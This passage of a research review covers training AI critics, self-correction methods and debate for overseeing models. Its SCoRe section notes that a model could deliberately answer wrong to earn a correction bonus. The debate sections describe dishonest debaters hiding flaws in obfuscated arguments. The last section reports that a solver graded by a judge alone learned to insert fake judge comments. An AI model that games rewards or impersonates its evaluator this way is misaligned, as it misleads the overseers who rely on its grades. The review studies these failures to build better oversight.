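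### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Since CriticGPT, researchers have also developed critics that write critiques for another model to use and critics that argue before a judge, which later sections cover. Much of the recent work on critics for human readers concerns scientific papers, where a critic has to assess methods and claims as well as find outright mistakes. The largest studies in 2026 used general models with elaborate prompts and tools, and didn't train them as critics.

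*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, by Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final version. The AI reviews did not include scores or replace any human reviewers.

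To measure recall, the researchers had a model insert 783 errors into earlier papers. Reviews written with a single prompt identified 42.9% of the errors, while the full system identified 63.9%. The stage that looked for errors about a paper's significance found 53.2% of them, but the final review mentioned only 44.8%. This resembles detecting a flaw without stating it, except that the system had already stated some of the flaws and then dropped them while compiling its review.

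In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on papers from eight fields. One of the systems, the open-source OpenAIReview, reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary, so it can detect when a later claim contradicts an earlier definition. With GPT-5.5, it had the best individual result, catching 71.6% of the inserted errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Combining OpenAIReview's results from six models raised the share caught to 83.3%, though a reader would have to check all six sets of comments.

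A critic with high recall may still make many comments that aren't worth reading. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments per paper even on papers that ranked highly on measures such as citations, awards or review scores, and about 22 on weaker papers. On a public version of OpenAIReview, users cast 1.44 positive votes on comments for every negative one, so about 41% of votes were negative. Most complaints were about false or trivial criticisms. Users chose which comments to vote on, so the share of positive votes doesn't measure precision.

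### What 45 scientists made of the criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, give the most detailed evidence on precision. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three prompted models with access to each paper's files and a web search. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they judged whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The table calls a criticism "fully useful" if it met all three standards:

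| Reviewer | Correct | Fully useful | Fully useful ratings, out of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | 544 of 1,139 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | 244 of 833 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 259 of 442 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 260 of 475 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 236 of 460 |

The percentages are averages across papers. The counts in the last column are somewhat inflated for every reviewer because two scientists rated the criticisms of 27 papers.

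The models made more incorrect or unclear criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant. Of the three models, only GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of fully useful criticisms than the top-rated human. The human still made about twice as many fully useful criticisms, because the researchers limited each AI review to five points. Kim and colleagues describe this limit as a stricter standard for the AI reviewers, but it may also have helped them by encouraging them to leave out weak points.

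About 26% of the models' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. They were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the criticisms that human reviewers had also raised. Three AI reviewers together covered only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, so replacing the human panel with them would lose more than half of those criticisms.

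Adding AI reviewers may bring less variety than adding human ones. When the researchers paired criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this difference arises because the AI reviews were shorter, so each match was a larger share of the possible pairs.

The scientists' judgements were also uncertain. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% on how significant it was. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the results may not apply to papers with more serious flaws.

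### Whether the reviews changed anyone's mind

At AAAI-26, authors and committee members completed 5,834 questionnaires, about 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. On a five-point scale, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews at identifying technical errors. They also rated AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points. One would expect all three differences from a critic that raises more objections. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't, but participation was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system.

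Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Biswas and colleagues didn't test whether those changes led to better decisions. Nearly half of the committee members thought the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and a similar share thought it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have noticed.

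### Trained reviewers and prompted ones

Some developers have trained models to review papers. *PRISM*, by Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), compares three fine-tuned reviewers (SEA-E, CycleReviewer and DeepReview) with two that it classes as prompted (Reviewer2 and TreeReview). The researchers had a model collect the criticisms in human and AI reviews of 600 papers, discard the invalid ones and separate critical flaws from minor ones. They then measured how many of the critical flaws each reviewer found.

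DeepReview found 34.9% of the critical flaws on average, human reviewers 31.1% and CycleReviewer 22.3%. Reviewer2 found the most, so training a model as a reviewer didn't guarantee better recall than prompting one. Reviewer2 is an ambiguous example of prompting, however, because Phan and colleagues also describe it as a trained two-stage model when they discuss earlier work.

The test can't count flaws that every reviewer missed, and it relies on a small Gemini model to classify criticisms as valid or invalid. The five systems also differ in many ways besides their training. OpenAI's comparison of CriticGPT with a similarly trained ChatGPT is better evidence that critic training itself helps, but it covers only short programs and 2024 models.

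## Training critics that help a model revise its answer

A model answers, a critic comments on the answer, and the model answers again after reading the comments. The critic can be a separate model or the same one, and these steps can repeat. A scientist or programmer who reads a critique can ignore the bad comments, but when the critique goes straight back to the model, nobody filters it, and a mistaken criticism can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

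The net gain from a round is the number of wrong answers made right minus the number of right answers made wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After a critique, it fixes 20% of the 40 wrong answers, which is 8, and spoils 10% of the 60 right ones, which is 6. It now has 62 right answers, a net gain of 2. The earlier formula for disputed answers applies here too. Subtracting $a$, the share that were right at first, from its result gives

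$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)\,F - a\,B,$$

where $F$ is the share of wrong answers the revision fixes and $B$ the share of right answers it breaks.

With the same $F$ and $B$, a more accurate model gains less from revision and can lose accuracy. If it starts with 80 of 100 answers right, it fixes 4, breaks 8 and ends with 76. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of $a = F/(F+B)$, which is 67% here. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats repeated revision as a chain of such rounds. If $F$ and $B$ stayed constant, accuracy would settle at 67% whatever the model's first score. In practice the rates change, since the wrong answers that survive several rounds are probably the hardest to fix.

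### Revision before anyone trained for it

In 2023, asking a model to revise its answers usually lowered its accuracy overall. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer, review their own answers and answer again without any outside feedback. On 200 of the GSM8K school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may push it towards another option.

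Earlier studies had reported gains from revision, which Huang and colleagues attributed to how those studies ran their tests. Some used the answer key to stop the loop once an answer was right, which sets $B$ to zero. This raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%, but someone who already has the answers doesn't need the model. Another study left useful instructions out of the first prompt and included them only in the feedback. On its writing task, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

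Revision also takes several replies, so a fair comparison is with a method that uses just as many. The usual choice is majority voting, in which the model answers the question several times and the most common answer is chosen. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine replies per question, while voting over nine independent replies reached 88.2%.

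### Training a model to correct itself

Imitation mostly failed to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers when Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They tested the model on 500 competition problems from a set called MATH. After its first answer, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. The two columns of changes are shares of all 500 problems.

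| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitate successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitate wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers followed by right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

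The successful corrections all began with a wrong answer, so they didn't teach the model to leave a right answer alone. When examples of right answers that stayed right were added to the paired data, the model stopped changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues also found that the trained model's mistakes differed from the original model's mistakes in the training data. The trained model got better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

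Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But a plain reward for a right second answer still taught the model to improve its first answer and then repeat it. On the training problems, that earns as much as real correction. SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues developed, discourages this in two stages. In the first, it rewards right second answers while a penalty holds the first answers close to the original model's, so the model can only score better by revising. In the second, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the total is

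$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a model earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice and −1 for spoiling a right answer.

These totals allow reward hacking, because a model could get a higher reward by giving a wrong first answer on purpose and then fixing it. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where the share of correct first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

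SCoRe's net gain was 4.4 points, compared with a loss of 11.2 for the untrained model. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the model mainly learned when to leave its answer alone. Fixing wrong answers mattered more on a programming test, where the trained model went from 52.4% to 64.6% by fixing 15.2% of all the programs and breaking 3.0%.

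Some of SCoRe's final accuracy on MATH comes from better first answers. A version trained only to answer once scored 61.8%, so learning to revise added another 2.6 points but required a second reply. The extra reply seems to be a reasonable use of computing time. With 32 replies per problem, voting over 32 independent answers added 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers, each revised once, added 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one round of revision.

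### Rewarding a critic for the revision

SCoRe trains one model to both answer and revise, whereas CTRL, a method from Xie and colleagues, leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate critic for computer programs. The critic discusses the program's strengths and weaknesses, suggests changes and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. During training, it receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to rate the critique itself.

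Useful critiques are rare at first, so the critic begins with supervised fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues ran each program and gave the model the results as a hint, such as the exact error message, while it wrote example critiques. They then removed the hints and trained the critic to write the same critiques without them. This improved its verdicts but not the revisions, because it led the answering model to fix 3.5% of programs and break 3.0%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then made the difference:

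| Critic, on hard programming-competition problems | Programs right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| CTRL, one round | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote all these programs, and the CTRL critic is a trained copy of it. With one round, the trained critic did as well as an untrained one that could see the test results (both 11.8%). The trained critic also kept improving the programs over five rounds, although its training covered only one.

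The critic could also help a stronger model. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, accuracy on the same problems rose from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. But on a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o scored 34.1% with the trained critic and 35.5% with the untrained one. The paper's headline relative improvement of 106.1% refers to the rise from 7.9% to 16.2%. Qwen's average accuracy across all three programming tests rose from 38.8% to 42.8%. Xie and colleagues don't compare the five rounds with voting or choosing among an equal number of fresh programs.

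### Why a critic also needs to judge the first answer

If a critic's reward depends only on whether the revised answer is correct, the critic can be rewarded for a false verdict and get nothing for a true one. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 6 as 92. The critic correctly says that the multiplication is wrong, but the model tries again and gets 112, so the critic's reward is 0. Now suppose the model correctly answers 102 and the critic says that it is wrong. The model checks, gets 102 again, and the critic's reward is 1.

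Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied what this does to a critic for school maths problems. They tried three rewards:

- The revision reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The progress reward is the revision reward minus 1 if the first answer was already right.
- The correction reward is 1 for a wrong answer made right, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right and 0 for a wrong final answer.

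The revision and progress rewards made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but got little better at fixing wrong ones. It makes sense that the two rewards had the same effect, because for any given first answer they differ by a constant and so rank critiques of that answer in the same order. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive. It gives as much reward for fixing one wrong answer as for preserving five right ones, so a critic can gain reward by challenging answers that are probably right. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

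Critique-RL rewards the verdict directly, in two stages:

1. **Judge.** The critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The revision doesn't count yet.
2. **Help.** The critic earns the revision reward plus a smaller reward for a right verdict. A penalty also keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

The second stage therefore maximises

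$$\mathbf{1}[\text{revision right}] + \beta_1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{verdict right}] - \beta_2\,D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the critic has moved from its first-stage version. The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, though Xi and colleagues report that the exact values of these weights matter little.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both answering model and critic, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4% with a critic trained by Critique-RL. A critic trained with CTRL's reward reached 53.9%. The critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time with Critique-RL and 71.4% with CTRL's reward. This gap is larger than the gap in final accuracy, presumably because a model told that it is wrong may still be unable to find the right answer. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, skipping the first stage of Critique-RL lowered final accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6%, and skipping the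 second lowered it to 45.9%.

Critics helped stronger answering models less. On MATH problems, the trained critic raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 84.6% to 86.6% and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 79.1% to 80.3%. Such models make fewer mistakes for a critic to fix, and more of their answers are already correct and could be made wrong by revision.

### Training the critic or the answering model

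If training a critic takes extra effort, developers might do better to spend that effort on the answering model. Xi and colleagues tested this on MATH with Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning on the answering model alone gave 49.8%, and SCoRe gave 56.5%, compared with 58.4% for Critique-RL. They also compared Critique-RL with majority voting by the directly trained model. One pass through the loop produces an answer, a critique and a revision, so they allowed the directly trained model three answers for each pass:

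| Texts generated per problem | Directly trained model, voting | Critique-RL, voting over revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| 6 | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| 12 | 56.8% | 65.9% |

Critique-RL was clearly ahead at every budget. The budgets count texts, and equal numbers of texts take only roughly equal computation, because the texts differ in length and the model has to read everything that came before when it writes a revision.

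The bigger doubt is whether the directly trained model was a strong enough baseline, since its training added only four points. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-7B only to imitate 50,000 solutions that GPT-4o had judged correct, and it reached 61.5% on MATH. That model answers once, without a critic, yet it scored higher than Critique-RL's 58.4%. The two teams used different training data and perhaps different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But direct training can evidently achieve much more than 49.8%, and the case for a separate critic would be stronger if a model with one beat a well-trained model that answers alone.

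One practical advantage of a separate critic is that developers can attach it to other models, as Xi and colleagues did, without retraining them.

### Rewarding the change of answer

A model also needs to respond well to feedback that may be right, wrong or uninformative. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) trains the answering model to do this. The feedback comes from fixed templates that oppose the answer, support it or ask for a check, and contains no information about the question. Because training mixes the three, the model can't succeed by changing its answer whenever the feedback sounds critical.

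ReCrit rewards the change between the first and second answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Name | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

A reward for the final answer alone would treat the two rows that end in a right answer as equal, and likewise the two that end in a wrong one. With ReCrit, correcting a wrong answer gains 1.1 over leaving it wrong, while spoiling a right answer loses 1.6. Changing an answer therefore pays only if the change is at least 1.45 times as likely to correct a mistake as to create one. ("Sycophancy" here covers any right answer made wrong, even after supportive feedback, which is broader than giving in to a user.)

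Xu and colleagues tested ReCrit on questions from chemistry, biology and earth science. The average final accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B rose from 38.15% to 51.49%. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, reached 40.54%. The improvement came entirely from the second answer, because the accuracy of the first answer fell from 39.2% to 37.9%.

It is harder to tell from these results how selectively the model revises its answers. Averaged over the three subjects, the trained 4B model changed 19.1% of all answers from wrong to right, up from 0.3% before training, and 5.5% from right to wrong, up from 1.4%. If a model fixed the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled the same share of its right ones, revision would lower accuracy once more than about 68% of its first answers were right.

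A step-by-step comparison on the larger Qwen3.5-9B helps to explain this:

| Version | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for the change of answer | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| With tuned rewards and more weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a finalisation module | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

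The training itself nearly tripled corrections and reduced spoiled answers. The rise in spoiled answers came with the finalisation module, a separate model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. Xu and colleagues present it mainly as a way to tidy up the output, but it is also another attempt at the question. The untrained model didn't have this module, so about a quarter of the 10.2-point gain on the 9B model doesn't come from the new reward.

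For comparison, Qwen3-max, a much larger model, received the same feedback without further training. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 58.4% to 58.2%, whereas GPT-3.5's accuracy had dropped sharply in 2023.

### Critics for one particular writer

All these rewards depend on an answer key or a set of tests, which an essay doesn't have. A model judge can score the essay before and after revision, but the change in score doesn't reliably show how good the critique was. The score might have risen on a second pass without the critique, or failed to rise because the writer lacked the skill to follow good advice.

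In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026), Kim, Khalifa and colleagues proposed training a critic for the particular model that will use its advice. They first compared existing models on writing tasks. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but these critiques helped the same writing model improve only a little more than smaller critics' did. Larger writing models followed identical critiques more closely and improved more.

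Their reward, TAIScore, comes from a judge that reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It first answers four questions:

1. Does the critique identify a real and important weakness?
2. Did the writer follow it?
3. Did the aspect that the critique addressed get better?
4. Are the critique and the revision still faithful to the task?

The judge then scores the critique from 1 to 10. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the same writer revises the draft once with each. GRPO compares the four scores, so neither the draft's quality nor the writer's skill can explain why one critique scored higher than another.

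The judge's view of what caused an improvement is still only an opinion, but Kim and colleagues also tested it with a controlled experiment. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts with different feedback, and an evaluator scored the results on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks:

| Feedback to the writer | Gain over the draft (72.33 points) |
|---|---|
| Trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
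| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for a better final text | +2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

About one point of the gain therefore comes from revising at all, and the other 1.8 points depend on the critique matching the draft. The trained critic has eight billion parameters, so matching the writer mattered more here than the critic's size.

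Kim and colleagues then trained the writer with DPO to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts, so that it would write better without a critic. This raised its score to 75.96. Using only the reward for a better final text gave nearly the same score, 75.63. Critics trained for two smaller writers helped Qwen3-8B less, giving 74.62 and 75.08. Old advice may become too easy as the writer improves, so Kim and colleagues also alternated between training the critic and the writer for three rounds, which gave 76.72.

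These differences are small and measured on a scale set by a model. A blind test with three students on 50 tasks is somewhat reassuring. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with TAIScore on 42 tasks and the original on 3, with 5 ties. They also preferred the alternating version on 36 tasks and the single-stage version on 5. The method still depends on its judge, although Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same best critique as that judge for 89.5% of 200 sampled tasks.

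### Learning to solve by learning to critique

Writing critiques might also make a model better at answering in the first place. In critique fine-tuning, the model sees a question and an answer of doubtful quality and learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of it. At test time, it just solves problems, without critiquing anything. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 such critiques, in which GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. They compared this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 original solutions, on solutions that GPT-4o had checked or on solutions it had written. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests:

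| Model (7 billion parameters) | Before training | Best ordinary fine-tuning | Critique fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Two further results on Qwen2.5-Math suggest that critiques don't help only because they are longer than solutions or contain more of GPT-4o's knowledge. Shorter critiques still gave 55.2%, and critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly better than solutions written by GPT-4o.

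Wang and colleagues used scores on 500 MATH problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, and MATH is also one of the six tests. This could inflate the results, but without MATH the lead over the best ordinary fine-tuning is still 2.1 to 9.0 points. Two of the other tests are very small, one with only 30 questions.

Critique fine-tuning also took little compute. It used 8 GPU-hours, not counting the compute GPT-4o used to write the critiques, and the trained model averaged 50.2% on five maths tests. A reinforcement-learning project that used 1,152 GPU-hours reached 50.9%.

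This is good evidence that critiques can be better training material than solutions for small maths models. It fits the earlier finding that fallacy exercises improved small models' scores on logic tests. However, the team that proposed critique fine-tuning ran all the comparisons of it here, so none of them is independent. The comparisons also don't measure whether the trained models became better critics or could use a critique to revise their own answers.

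## Training models to argue before a judge

Most of the rewards in the previous section depend on an answer key or a set of tests. Debate can train models without either. Two models argue about an answer, a judge decides who won, and that decision is the reward. The judge may be unable to check the answer without help, but the opposing model is more likely to win if it points out errors.

### The debate game

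Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a training method. It works as follows:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example the model that said the most useful true thing.
4. One model's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

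The two players can be copies of one model, which is self-play again. After training, users need only the opening answer.

In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to understand just one new fact at each step, without the debaters listing everything about both places.

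The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also worked out what the game could achieve with perfect players. Suppose a debater says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, which is two too many. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but can't check a million of them. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent picks that half, and the debater has to split it again. After about 20 splits, the two players disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

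In complexity theory, a judge who can only do quick checks can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge, given one answer with supporting evidence and no opponent, can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

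Irving and colleagues' only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw just a few pixels of each image, and two competing agents chose which ones. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But debaters that use words can invent evidence, which these agents could not do because they could only reveal real pixels.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

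Barnes and Christiano described a serious objection, the problem of obfuscated arguments, in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime. The dishonest one says that it is, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to show which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

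Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to have the opponent estimate probabilities. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose an argument has ten parts, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true and gives a low probability that all ten are true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten points and the prover gains little. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without finding the flaw.

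The drawback is that some true arguments also lose. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. "Most studies find that the drug works" can still be true if a few of the studies are bad, but a proof that needs every step to hold becomes less stable with each added step.

These guarantees are mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem in a July 2026 revision. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested a version of the game using language models trained with reinforcement learning. They report problems with the incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

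### Training debaters through self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) say they were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. They used difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, and each gave two speeches.

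The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, first trained to imitate earlier debates. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human judgements. During self-play, the model wrote two speeches at each of its turns, and the debate continued from both. The reward for each speech was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debates that followed. A form of DPO then trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher reward in each pair.

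During this training, the model's win rate against its other saved versions rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the debaters' reward never depended on whether the judge was right. For comparison, the researchers also trained models for consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. These models became more persuasive too, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less.

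However, the debaters' replies to each other don't seem to have helped much. Averaged over all the saved versions, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% of the time with a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, although neither had seen the other's case. The judge was also about as accurate when each debater gave only one speech, with no chance to reply, as it was with full debates. It apparently benefited mostly from seeing the evidence for both answers. The results therefore only weakly support Irving and colleagues' claim, which is about refuting lies.

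### One model as solver and critic

Arnesen and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend and measured the judge's accuracy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues let the model choose its own answer and measured whether debate training made that answer more accurate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.

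The researchers used maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. In the debate runs, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The solver's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it, so a weaker model was grading a stronger one for most of the training.

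Each debate has four steps:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward is $r$, the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

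If six of the eight votes go to the solver, for example, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. To train both roles, the system randomly chooses either the solution or the critique, samples several versions of it and continues each one to a verdict. Each role therefore gets about half of the training, and both update the same model.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training, neither of which used a critic. In one, the judge read the solution alone. In the other, the model received a verifiable reward based on the known answer. The table shows the highest accuracy that the solver reached on problems outside its training set:

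| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% | 4 |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Training with the judge alone thus peaked 4.7 points below training with known answers, and debate made up 2.1 of those points:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%.$$

This percentage is uncertain because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. If the true peak with known answers were 75.9%, the bottom of its published uncertainty range, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap. The researchers also acknowledge that they treated several answers to the same problem as independent in their statistics, which overstates the certainty of debate's two-point lead.

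### Why the judge's stability matters more than the peak

The researchers could find these peaks only because they had the right answers. A developer who trains a model to write essays or plan research has no answer key and can't see when accuracy is highest. This is a serious problem when the judge works alone, because accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so training for too long did much less damage. In practice, that probably matters more than the extra two points.

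The difference seems to come from the judge. Kenton and colleagues tracked how well it separated right answers from wrong ones using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

$$\text{MCC} = (a_R - a_W)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

Here $a_R$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $a_W$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $q$ is the share of all answers the judge accepts.

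Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right. A judge that accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If the solver learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 98% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Its MCC would fall to 0.18, while the solver's average reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.96, even though it had solved no more problems.

Something like this happened when the judge worked alone. The solver learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it did so almost always. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem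 flawed.

The solver may have taken longer to exploit the judge partly because it changed more slowly during debate training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The impersonation was still missing late in training, which suggests that the critic did make a difference, but a run without a critic at the same low learning rate would isolate the critic's effect better.

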